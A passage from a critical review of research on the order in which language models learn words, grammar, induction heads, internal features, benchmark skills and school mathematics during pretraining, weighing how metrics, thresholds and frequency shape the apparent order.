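| Property of the word | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Usually occurs in long sentences | Later in three of the four models | Later |
| Has many letters | Earlier | Later |
| Refers to something concrete | No effect | Earlier |
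| Is a noun | Later than verbs and adjectives in the two left-to-right models | Earlier than verbs and adjectives |

Chang and Bergen suspect that short words are harder for models because such words tend to have more meanings. Children can see and handle a cup, whereas the models learn only from text. They were trained on 852 million tokens, while a child hears roughly 19 million words in the first four years. Acquisition is also measured differently in children and models, since a child may understand a word long before saying it.

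The orders look more alike for grammar. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from different random seeds. They gave each copy 96 tests, most of which check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one. All copies ended above chance on 64 of the tests. When these 64 tests were ranked by how long each copy took to reach 90% of its final accuracy, the average correlation between the copies' rankings was 0.74.

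Evanson and colleagues compared three of the tests with the speech of 54 Hebrew-speaking children, who produced simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses. The models learned subject-verb agreement in the same order in 46 of 48 cases, while a random order would have matched in about 8. But many of the test sentences allow a shortcut. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" by matching it to "lady", the nearest noun, instead of "cat", the subject. When the two nouns differed in number, the models barely reached chance on questions and did no better than chance on relative clauses. The models may therefore match the children partly because the shortcut starts to work on the three sentence types in that order. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text scored above 75% on the sentences whose nouns differed in number.

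The models started learning later skills before they had finished earlier ones. In each group of tests, including the group they learned last, 95% of the tests showed improvement within the first 300 steps. If the models had to finish one skill before starting the next, scores on the later groups should not have improved so early. Evanson and colleagues left open whether frequency or complexity determines the order. They cite Weber and colleagues (2021), who found that models learn rarer constructions later but from fewer examples. That finding is consistent with earlier learning helping later learning, but doesn't prove it.

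### Induction heads

Checkpoints can also show when a particular mechanism forms inside the network. The best-known case is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in 34 transformers. It allows a model to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Suppose a passage has mentioned the Dursleys, a name that the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and has now reached "urs" for the second time. The mechanism takes three steps:

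1. At every position, an attention head in an early layer copies in the identity of the previous token. The position of the first "leys" therefore also holds the information that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", a head in a later layer searches for positions that have "urs" as their previous token, and it finds the first "leys".
3. The later head copies "leys" into the prediction and raises its probability.

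The later head is the induction head. Because the rule works for any pair of tokens, researchers can detect these heads with random sequences that the model has never seen. The rule can also make predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before the first mention of "Mrs Potter". When induction heads formed, the loss on "Potter" went up, even though the model had improved overall. This is the kind of forgetting that Chang and colleagues described.

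Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. At 0.4, the correct token's probability is typically 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

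The timing alone would be weak evidence that the heads cause the improvement, but Olsson and colleagues also ran experiments. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. In another experiment, they changed the architecture so that a head could search for a blend of each token and the one before it, which builds in the first of the three steps. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two layers, but with this change they developed in-context learning. Deeper models developed it sooner than usual. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational, and each model had only about 15 checkpoints.

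The changed architecture also provides rare evidence that learning one thing can depend on learning another. When the architecture supplied the first step, the full mechanism formed earlier, so having to learn that step had probably delayed it. But these are two parts of one small mechanism, and the result doesn't show that abilities such as arithmetic and algebra are linked in the same way.

The figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens turns out to depend on how the model is trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form:

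$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of sequences per step and $C$ is the number of tokens per sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With Pythia's 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 steps, or 800 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Comparing emergence times in tokens between models with different batch sizes can therefore be misleading.

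Induction heads also depend on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that repeat a pair of tokens. When the share was smaller, the heads were weaker but began to form at about the same time, and at 30% they didn't form at all. They also didn't form when the sequences had 16 tokens or fewer.

### Features and hidden jumps

Researchers already knew how to look for induction heads. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used a more general method. At each token, a layer of the model produces a long list of numbers. A feature is a direction in the space of these numbers that is active for something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Ge and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a separate network that represents the states of 32 Pythia checkpoints with one shared set of features. Each feature has its own strength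 at each checkpoint, so researchers can plot that strength over training like a learning curve.

Most features that were not there from the start began to form around step 1,000. By then, the loss had already fallen close to the lowest value that unigram and bigram prediction allow, which fits the word-frequency phase that Michaelov and colleagues found. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those for induction and the wider context mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model acquired features for plural nouns before features that recognise the phrase between the noun and the verb.

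The general link between complexity and timing was much weaker. Ge and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate 100 features from simple to complex. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time when each feature was strongest, so complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation. Complex features may also be active less often, in which case frequency could explain even that 10%.

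Estimates of when induction emerges differ. Earlier work that van der Wal and colleagues cite found that induction heads form in Pythia models between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most of the induction features appeared after step 10,000. These results may both be correct, because a head that can continue random sequences is different from a feature that responds to repeated pairs in ordinary text. But the emergence time for one mechanism can differ tenfold depending on what a researcher measures.

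A model can also keep changing internally while its test scores stay flat. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that detectors for general grammatical categories replaced detectors for single tokens, even after accuracy had levelled off. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that models formed features for the intermediate steps of a calculation before the loss on the task fell at all. Removing single features of this kind from the trained models damaged their performance, so an ability may depend on parts that the model learned before the loss began to fall.

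Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes under smooth loss curves. Their method, POLCA, divides the change in loss on each example between different directions of movement in the weights. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights between two checkpoints and the $b$ are directions at right angles to each other. The first factor is how steeply the loss on example $x$ changes along direction $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved that way. If movement along one direction lowers the loss by 0.5 while movement along another raises it by 0.4, the ordinary curve shows a drop of only 0.1. The full method adds a correction for curvature and then groups examples whose losses change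 at the same time along the same direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Groups based on ordinary loss curves matched the position of the digit in the answer, but none separated out carrying. Carries made up only 51% of the best one, compared with 97% of the best POLCA group. More than a third of the POLCA groups also had a jump after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, while the ordinary curves had no jumps that late.

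In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups with a grammatical theme, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This fits the idea that a single token can depend on several quanta, but it doesn't show that most learning happens in jumps. For each direction, the analysis leaves out about half of the tokens because their loss rose in that direction, and the researchers chose the final labels by hand.

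### What repetition across runs proves

*PolyPythias* is the most thorough check on whether these results depend on the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. Van der Wal and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size and keeping the training data and all other settings the same.

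To find phases of training, they used a hidden Markov model, following the approach of *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*. They first calculated summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. A hidden Markov model assumes that a run passes through a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical statistics and its own probabilities of switching to the others. A fitting procedure finds the states that best account for the whole sequence and assigns every checkpoint to one of them. Van der Wal and colleagues fixed the number of states at five, so the number of phases is an assumption. The real result is when the switches happen (in thousands of steps, with the spread between seeds):

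| Parameters | First switch | Second switch | Third switch | Fourth switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The four smaller model sizes are very regular, but the largest is not, even though its row leaves out two runs that went wrong. In those two, the loss spiked and accuracy dropped. Their weights had entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth, and later fell back from the fifth to the first. They left the usual path well before their accuracy dropped, but predicting a run's final accuracy from its states took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which limits the states' use as an early warning.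 These two runs also don't prove that a model needs to pass through the fourth state, because the same instability could have caused both the skipped state and the poor accuracy.

Runs with different seeds also agreed much less on individual answers than on averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were probably all making the same mistakes, and then settled at about 0.5. Two runs with nearly the same accuracy can therefore get different questions right. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern for individual tokens, with runs most alike while they were still reproducing word frequencies.

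The overall sequence repeats across seeds, which rules out the starting weights and the random order of the text as its causes. Michaelov and colleagues also ruled out the architecture, at least for small models. They trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same passages in the same order, and from step 80 onwards the predictions of any two models correlated at 0.93 or higher. They suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself determine the phases.

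But all these models learned from English text in which the same words and constructions are common, so frequency alone could produce the same order in every run, as with skills A and B. The learning-rate schedule is another shared cause. In the *PolyPythias* runs, the models' internal representations changed fastest around step 2,000, when the warm-up ended, and then more and more slowly as the learning rate fell, so some of the phases may reflect the schedule.

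More runs of the same kind wouldn't help much. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that the early switches may happen too consistently across seeds for researchers to tell what they are connected with. If every run forms induction heads and changes state at nearly the same step, researchers can't see what happens when one occurs without the other. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to intervene in training. Olsson and colleagues did this by building in the first step of induction, and others have suppressed a model's syntactic attention while it learns.

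## When checkpoints pass tasks, benchmarks and school mathematics

The comparison with a school curriculum comes mainly from benchmarks and small tasks, which test whether a checkpoint can answer a science question, translate a word or add two numbers. These tests are closer to what people use models for than matching bigram counts is, but when an ability seems to appear depends heavily on how researchers score the answers.

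### Benchmarks that rise early and late

Yang and colleagues plotted benchmark scores over the training of six models: four with 7 billion parameters (Baichuan, DeepSeek, Amber and OpenLLaMA), Yi with 34 billion, and a larger DeepSeek with 67 billion. On five benchmarks, most of them tests of common sense, accuracy rose quickly, mostly in the first 300 billion tokens, and then flattened. On four others, it typically rose later.

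| Benchmark | What it tests | Score from guessing | Main rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 50% | Early |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits an ambiguous sentence | 50% | Early |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 50% | Early |
| HellaSwag | How a described scene continues | 25% | Early |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 20% | Early |
| SIQA | Social situations | 33% | Later |
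| ARC | School science | 25% | Later |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science facts applied to new cases | 25% | Later |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | Later |

Yang and colleagues read these curves as a progression from basic understanding to higher-order skills, and suggested that learning in one domain can promote learning in another. The curves can't show that one domain helps another, because nobody trained a version of these models with less of the supposedly basic material to test whether common sense helped a model learn science.

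Even the order from basic to advanced is less clear than it sounds, because the study describes each benchmark's questions but doesn't measure how advanced the benchmark is. It classes SIQA, which asks about people's motives and feelings, as advanced and HellaSwag as fundamental, and it puts even the easy version of ARC in the late group. Yang and colleagues also report that their models improved in mathematics, physical reasoning and common sense in "a relatively synchronized manner". If that refers to the tasks as well as the models, it fits poorly with separate stages.

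Some features of the curves probably come from one model's training text. Amber's coding scores dropped between 200 and 300 billion tokens of training, and Yang and colleagues suspect its dataset was the cause. Their finding about exams is more solid. Within each model, scores on MMLU and two Chinese exam benchmarks, CMMLU and C-Eval, followed very similar curves, so a developer could use one to predict another. But these exams test much of the same material, so the similarity is weak evidence of links between different abilities.

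### How scoring changes the order

Three of the five early benchmarks have only two options per question, so a model that has learned nothing scores 50% on them. A threshold of 50% would put their emergence at the very start of training. To compare tests with different numbers of options, researchers can subtract the guessing score $c$:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1 - c}.$$

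An accuracy of 70% on PIQA and one of 55% on MMLU both give a score of 40% after correcting for guessing. The correction rescales a curve but doesn't remove the noise near chance. On a four-option test with 500 questions, random guessing scores 27% or more about one time in six. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, which presents a competition on testing models early in training, reports that standard benchmarks are barely useful for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters during the first 200 billion tokens, because scores stay close to chance and larger models don't reliably beat smaller ones. A model whose score stays flat early in training may therefore be learning things the benchmark can't detect.

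The multiple-choice format can also hide learning. Some researchers list the options as A, B, C and D and look at which letter the model prefers, so the model also has to learn to connect letters with options. If it learns the science first, its score will jump when it later learns the format. Other researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each answer. This avoids the problem with letters but can still hide progress. If the probability of the right answer doubles from 2% to 4% while that of the most probable wrong answer rises from 3% to 5%, the model's loss on the right answer falls, but it still gets the question wrong.

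When the model has to write the answer itself, scoring is usually all or nothing. Yang and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who argued that whether an ability seems to emerge depends heavily on the metric. The argument relies on the fact that if an answer has $k$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^k$.

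| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy, 1-token answers | Accuracy, 5-token answers | Accuracy, 10-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If a model's per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 99%, it will seem to acquire ten-token answers suddenly and late. Scoring whole answers can also reverse the order of two tasks. If a model gets 85% of tokens right on a task with one-token answers and 92% on a task with five-token answers, it will get 85% of whole answers right on the first task and 66% on the second.

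Du and colleagues (2024) objected that scoring doesn't explain everything. They plotted performance against pretraining loss and found that models of different sizes did about equally well at the same loss. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even when they used a continuous score. If these findings hold generally, a large model should acquire abilities in the same order as a small one, only after fewer tokens. They wouldn't explain why one task needs a lower loss than another. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so two models trained on different mixtures can have the same loss and be good at different things.

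A different, equally sensible way of scoring could easily change the order in which models appear to learn benchmarks as unlike each other as BoolQ and MMLU. Whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually matters little for this order.

### Ninety-one small tasks

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* uses much simpler tests and states in advance what order to expect. Only exact answers count as correct on its 91 tasks. The 53 simple ones include copying a string of letters, making a noun plural, naming a country's capital, translating a word and finding a fact in a short passage. Some of these come from a 1976 kit of psychological tests. The other 38 are composite tasks that chain simple operations. In one, the model has to turn "run" into "RUNNING". In another, it has to turn the Spanish word "hola" into "olleh", which is "hello" backwards.

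The researchers call their proposal the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, and it has three parts:

1. A composite task emerges no earlier than the simple tasks it consists of.
2. Different models learn the tasks in a similar order.
3. Tasks that look similar inside the model have similar learning curves.

This goes further than the quantization model, in which skills are independent of each other. The text describes nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters: three from the OLMo 2 family, one Olmo 3, three Pythia models, Amber and Crystal. The main results table also includes a tenth, Pythia 2.8B. In the main analysis, a task counts as having emerged once accuracy passes 80%, and tasks that never pass that threshold tie for last place.

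Copying and easy pronoun questions ("Alice told Bob that she would be late. Who is 'she'?") emerged early in all the models. Changing between capital and lower-case letters came next, followed by plurals and -ing forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Arithmetic with several steps and harder reasoning came near the end. The researchers compared the order of tasks in each pair of models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 over the 45 pairs, with a mean of 0.81.

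As expected, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts in most cases (54 of 76). It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. If the three tasks in each case emerged in random order and never tied, the composite would be last in only about 25 of the 76. The paper doesn't explain how 38 composite tasks give 76 cases.

### Why composite tasks usually come later

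Random order is too weak a baseline, because a composite task would tend to come later even if learning its parts didn't help. Suppose a model gets the -ing form right 88% of the time and capitals right 88% of the time. If its mistakes on the two steps are independent, the probabilities multiply, as with ten-token answers, and it gets both right only 77% of the time. Both simple tasks have passed the 80% threshold and the composite hasn't, although the model may have been improving at all three for equally long.

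Some composite tasks also satisfied the rule without testing it, because a task that never emerges can't emerge too early. When the researchers later tried to predict learning curves, they dropped 12 of the 38 tasks because their accuracy hardly changed during training. These were composites involving reversal, and their accuracy usually stayed at zero. If they make up the same share of the 76 cases, they account for 24 of the 54 successes, and the rule held in 30 of the other 52 cases, or 58%.

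The 22 exceptions are more informative than the successes, because a model that worked through the steps in order should rarely do better on a composite task than on one of its steps. All three of the strong exceptions involve finding the first letter. The test design may partly explain this. The simple task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks start from one word. Translation also allows a shortcut, because a model that skips the translation and gives the first letter of "hello" is also right for "hola".

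A model may also have learned to do a composite task directly. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) cites research on models' internals that found several interacting mechanisms, closer to a "bag of heuristics" than to one algorithm. The dependencies in the Implicit Curriculum paper describe how the researchers built the tasks, and the paper doesn't claim that the model solves them the same way. So the order in which abilities emerge can't show that the model needed the parts to learn the whole.

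### Why models agree on the order

Support for the sequence claim depends on how emergence is defined. The mean correlation between models from four families was 0.81, but agreement fell sharply when the researchers repeated the comparison for nine models with thresholds relative to each model's own best score on the task.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
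|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

When a model passes a fixed threshold depends on both how fast it learns the task and how good it eventually becomes. Suppose a model learns two tasks at the same pace, closing 63% of the remaining distance to its final score every 100 billion tokens, and ends up at 95% on one and 82% on the other. It passes 80% on the first task after 185 billion tokens and on the second after 371 billion. If the threshold is instead 80% of the final score, it passes both after 161 billion. So if all models find the same tasks hard, a fixed threshold will rank the tasks similarly for each model, whatever order it learned them in.

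Tasks that no model learns raise the correlation further. Suppose two models fail the same 40 of the 91 tasks and learn the other 51 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would be 0.81 on average, because the same 40 tasks come last for both. With only twelve shared failures, it would be 0.34. Twelve is the number of composites that the researchers dropped because they hardly changed.

The correlations between models fit this explanation quite well. Models of similar strength probably fail similar tasks. OLMo 2 1B correlates more strongly with Pythia 1.4B, a model of similar size from another family (0.92), than with OLMo 2 13B from its own family (0.72). The correlation between OLMo 2 7B and Crystal, which also has 7 billion parameters, is 0.92.

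Relative thresholds are also flawed, as the researchers point out, because a weak model can reach half of its best score early without being able to do the task at all. If its best accuracy is 4%, it only has to reach 2%, and a lucky answer or two may be enough. This noise lowers the correlation, so 0.5 probably understates how much the models agree about timing. The researchers argue that a fixed threshold marks the point where the underlying computation starts to work, perhaps because a circuit for the task has formed. That definition is reasonable for finding out when a model becomes useful, but a better comparison of learning order would use only tasks that both models eventually master, so that neither shared failures nor different final scores could affect the ranking.

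The checkpoints are also far apart. The paper gives a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, but about 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart. With 91 tasks and so few checkpoints, many tasks must emerge at the same checkpoint, and the rule for composite tasks counts such ties as successes. Pythia models form induction heads well within the first 50 billion tokens, so the order of the earliest tasks may not be visible.

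Several tasks also have very few questions. Basic arithmetic has ten, and one reading task has five. A model with a true accuracy of 70% gets at least nine out of ten right about 15% of the time. If it stayed at that accuracy for five checkpoints and its results were independent, it would have a 55% chance of passing an 80% threshold at least once. Requiring passes at three checkpoints in a row mostly removes this problem. The mean correlation under that requirement is 0.79, so lucky passes aren't the main reason for the agreement.

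The most useful comparison is between Amber and the code-heavy Crystal, which correlate at 0.87 in the main analysis and at 0.49 or 0.63 with relative thresholds. Even this comparison only weakly tests whether frequency determines the order, because more code doesn't necessarily make translation common and copying rare.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter why models learn tasks in a particular order. A developer could list tasks in the order models usually learn them and use the list to check whether a new model is ahead of schedule or behind, much as doctors use growth charts.

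### Predicting a learning curve from function vectors

The third part of the hypothesis links learning curves to what happens inside the model. A prompt may contain several solved examples, such as "run, running" and "jump, jumping", followed by a new word. The model's internal state just before the answer is a list of numbers that has to carry some information about which operation to perform. The researchers averaged this state over prompts that the model answered correctly and called the result a function vector. The term comes from earlier research, which found that adding such a vector can make a model perform the task without any examples. For OLMo 2 13B, they used the output of selected attention heads instead of the whole state.

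They then tried to predict the learning curve of a composite task without using any of its scores from training. The similarity of two tasks with function vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ is

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The predicted accuracy of the left-out task $c$ at time $t$ is a weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies at the same time:

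$$\hat a_c(t) = \sum_i w_i\, a_i(t), \qquad w = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}k_c.$$

Here $k_c$ lists the similarities between task $c$ and each of the others, and the small constant $\lambda$ stops the weights from becoming extreme. The weights depend only on the function vectors and stay the same throughout training. For instance, if the task of turning "CHILD" into "children" has nearly the same vector as turning "RUN" into "running", the method will give one task's curve a large weight when predicting the other's.

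Over 26 composite tasks, the average $R^2$ (here the squared correlation between the predicted and the true curve) was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points. For OLMo 2 7B, the predictions were almost perfect for translating from French and capitalising the result, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and an error of 2 points. They were worse for translating into French and capitalising, with an $R^2$ of 0.51 and an error of 7 points.

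These numbers are less impressive than they look. Most accuracy curves rise during training, so any two of them tend to be correlated. Squared correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted curve has the right height, so a curve half as high as the true one can still score a perfect 1. The paper doesn't report the obvious comparison, a prediction from the plain average of all the other tasks.

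The predictions got worse when the researchers based them only on simple tasks. The average error rose for every model, from 11 to 24 percentage points across all nine. $R^2$ rose slightly for OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M, but the error more than doubled for the first and rose by half for the second, so the predicted curves had about the right shape but were too high or too low. The worse results suggest that much of the earlier success came from near-duplicate tasks, such as the same translation with a different change of case. The researchers conclude that composite tasks share something that their simple parts don't capture, and call this a composition bottleneck.

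That conclusion is in tension with the idea of a curriculum built from simple parts. If learning the parts largely determined when a model could do the whole task, the parts' learning curves should have predicted the whole task's curve better. The method also can't forecast an ability the model doesn't yet have, because the vectors come only from correct answers. It does show that tasks with similar internal states tend to have similar learning curves, which would be useful for filling gaps in the record of a finished training run.

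### School mathematics

Unlike the composite tasks, whose order the researchers built in, the MathCAMPS test questions follow an order that educators had already written. Shubhra Mishra, Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman created the questions from the Common Core, a set of US school standards, to cover 44 skills from kindergarten to eighth grade. They then tested checkpoints of OLMo 2, Amber and Pythia. *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), an account of the project by Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, explains that each prompt included two solved problems. The models tended to learn skills in an order that correlated with the order taught in school, with simple arithmetic before algebra.

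Pythia 12B shows one exception to the correlation. After 28,000 training steps, or about 59 billion tokens, it did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. By 57,000 steps it had also made progress on first-grade word problems with numbers up to 20. Both fit the school order, but around the middle of training it started to become good at a sixth-grade skill, working out squares, cubes and other whole-number powers. By the end, only seven of the 44 skills had reached an accuracy of 30%. These included powers but not most of the skills from earlier grades.

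Frequency could easily explain this. There are few squares and cubes of small numbers, and they appear in many tables and textbooks, so a model can memorise them. A child needs to learn multiplication first to work out the answer, but a model can recall that "7 squared is 49" without being able to multiply.

Results from finished models suggest another reason for the correlation with school grades. The table shows the average accuracy of 22 models released by 2024 on MathCAMPS.

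| Grade | K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 87% | 91% | 89% | 87% | 70% | 59% | 78% | 57% | 38% |

Accuracy falls as the grade rises, with a rank correlation of about −0.88, although sixth-grade problems are easier than those from fourth or fifth grade. Problems from later grades tend to involve larger numbers, fractions and more steps, and every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If a skill counts as learned once accuracy passes a fixed threshold, a model that learned all 44 skills at the same pace would therefore still appear to learn them roughly in school order. The correlation is about what one would expect from the difficulty of the problems, even if early skills didn't support later ones.

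Models with similar average scores can also differ greatly on individual skills. Gemma 7B and phi-2 had almost the same overall accuracy, 62% and 63%. Gemma 7B scored 94% at arithmetic with large whole numbers and 19% at comparing fractions, both fourth-grade skills, while phi-2 scored 22% and 90%. These are final scores, not learning times, but the two models are very unlikely to have reached, say, 50% on these skills in the same order.

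*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception that is harder to explain by memory. Li and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 88 billion tokens of web text, filtered to contain only what US children learn up to fifth grade. The finished model was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit numbers, although schools teach single-digit division first because the longer method depends on it. Accuracy was measured after training, so the single-digit skill may have come first and then fallen behind. Still, the result shows that a model doesn't have to be good at a skill just because it is a prerequisite for children.

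Part of the problem is that a school grade is a crude measure of how skills depend on one another. Li and colleagues note that neighbouring standards sometimes cover the same operation and differ mainly in how fluent a child should be, a distinction that may mean little for a model. *Mathfish* (2024) describes a map of the Common Core, drawn by education experts, that links individual standards to related ones in other topics and grades. Researchers could use these links to test whether a model learns a skill after its supposed prerequisites, comparing only skills of similar difficulty. This would separate dependency from difficulty much better than a correlation with grades does.

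LittleLearner's training text leaves out advanced material, so it also allows a test that checkpoints of ordinary models can't provide. Li and colleagues compared it with a control model of the same size, trained the same way on unfiltered text. At 5 billion parameters, the two did about equally well on problems up to fifth grade, so a model doesn't need to see algebra to learn arithmetic. At 0.6 billion parameters, the smallest size, LittleLearner did better than the control, perhaps because it didn't have to use any of its limited capacity for high-school mathematics.

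The gap grew beyond fifth grade. Making LittleLearner larger helped somewhat with sixth- and seventh-grade problems, which share a lot with earlier arithmetic. On eighth-grade problems, its score stayed near zero at all three sizes. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the largest version solved fewer than half as many of these as the control did. Knowing the basics was not enough for the model to learn the advanced skill without examples of it.

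This still doesn't tell us whether the basics make the advanced skill cheaper to learn, because LittleLearner had no algebra text to learn from.

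## Experiments on whether one skill is a prerequisite for another

To find out whether one skill makes another easier to learn, researchers have to interfere with the earlier skill and measure the effect on the later one. They can block the earlier skill, remove the text that teaches it, or give it to the model in advance. If the later skill depends on the earlier one, giving the model the earlier skill in advance should make it learn the later one sooner.

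Without such an intervention, the evidence can conflict. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a model that fills in hidden words. During training, attention heads that follow grammatical links appeared suddenly, and soon afterwards the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This timing suggests that the second ability depends on the first. But among 25 fully trained BERT models with different random seeds, those whose attention followed grammar more closely were no better at grammar, which suggests that it does not.

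### Blocking syntactic attention

In "builds ugly nests", both "builds" and "ugly" have a grammatical link to "nests". Some attention heads mainly track one kind of link, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues measured this by picking the best head for each kind of link and counting how often its strongest attention from or to a word connected that word to the correct partner. The score jumped during a steep drop in the loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy then began to climb on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

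To suppress the attention pattern, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{linked pairs}} \gamma(x_i, x_j),$$

where $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between two grammatically linked words in any head, added up over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ discourages this attention and a negative one encourages it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

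| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppression lowered accuracy and removed its sudden rise. When the researchers shifted the jump in syntactic attention to other points in training, the improvement in grammar still came after it. This is good evidence that grammar depends on syntactic attention, but Chen and colleagues' word "necessary" seems too strong. Guessing scores 50% on BLiMP, so the suppressed models kept 17 of the 24 points above chance and must have learned much of their grammar some other way. Syntactically linked words also tend to be close together, so the penalty discourages attention to nearby words in general, and Chen and colleagues accept that a closely related pattern could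 be responsible for the effect.

Briefly suppressing syntactic attention made the model slightly better, and syntactic attention then formed sooner and more strongly than usual. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which suppressed models pick up at around step 6,000. If suppression lasted well beyond that point, syntactic attention never jumped, and ending suppression while the model was picking up the other strategy produced the worst models. The researchers chose 3,000 steps for the brief suppression because it gave the lowest test loss of the durations they tried, which makes the benefit look larger, and the benefit was no longer significant in longer runs. The brief suppression also ended long before syntactic attention normally forms, so it hardly counts as delaying a prerequisite.

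A similar experiment weakened the case for a better-known prerequisite, induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning, including kinds more abstract than copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that met the definition of an induction head and also helped with translation. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested the link by leaving out of the training loss every token that an induction head could predict, so learning to copy did not lower the loss. The models developed fewer and weaker induction heads and copied much less, yet they could still learn from examples in a prompt when the answer did not appear in it. Some induction heads remained, so they may still contribute, but copying and more abstract in-context learning depend on each other less than their timing suggested.

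### Supplying the earlier step in advance

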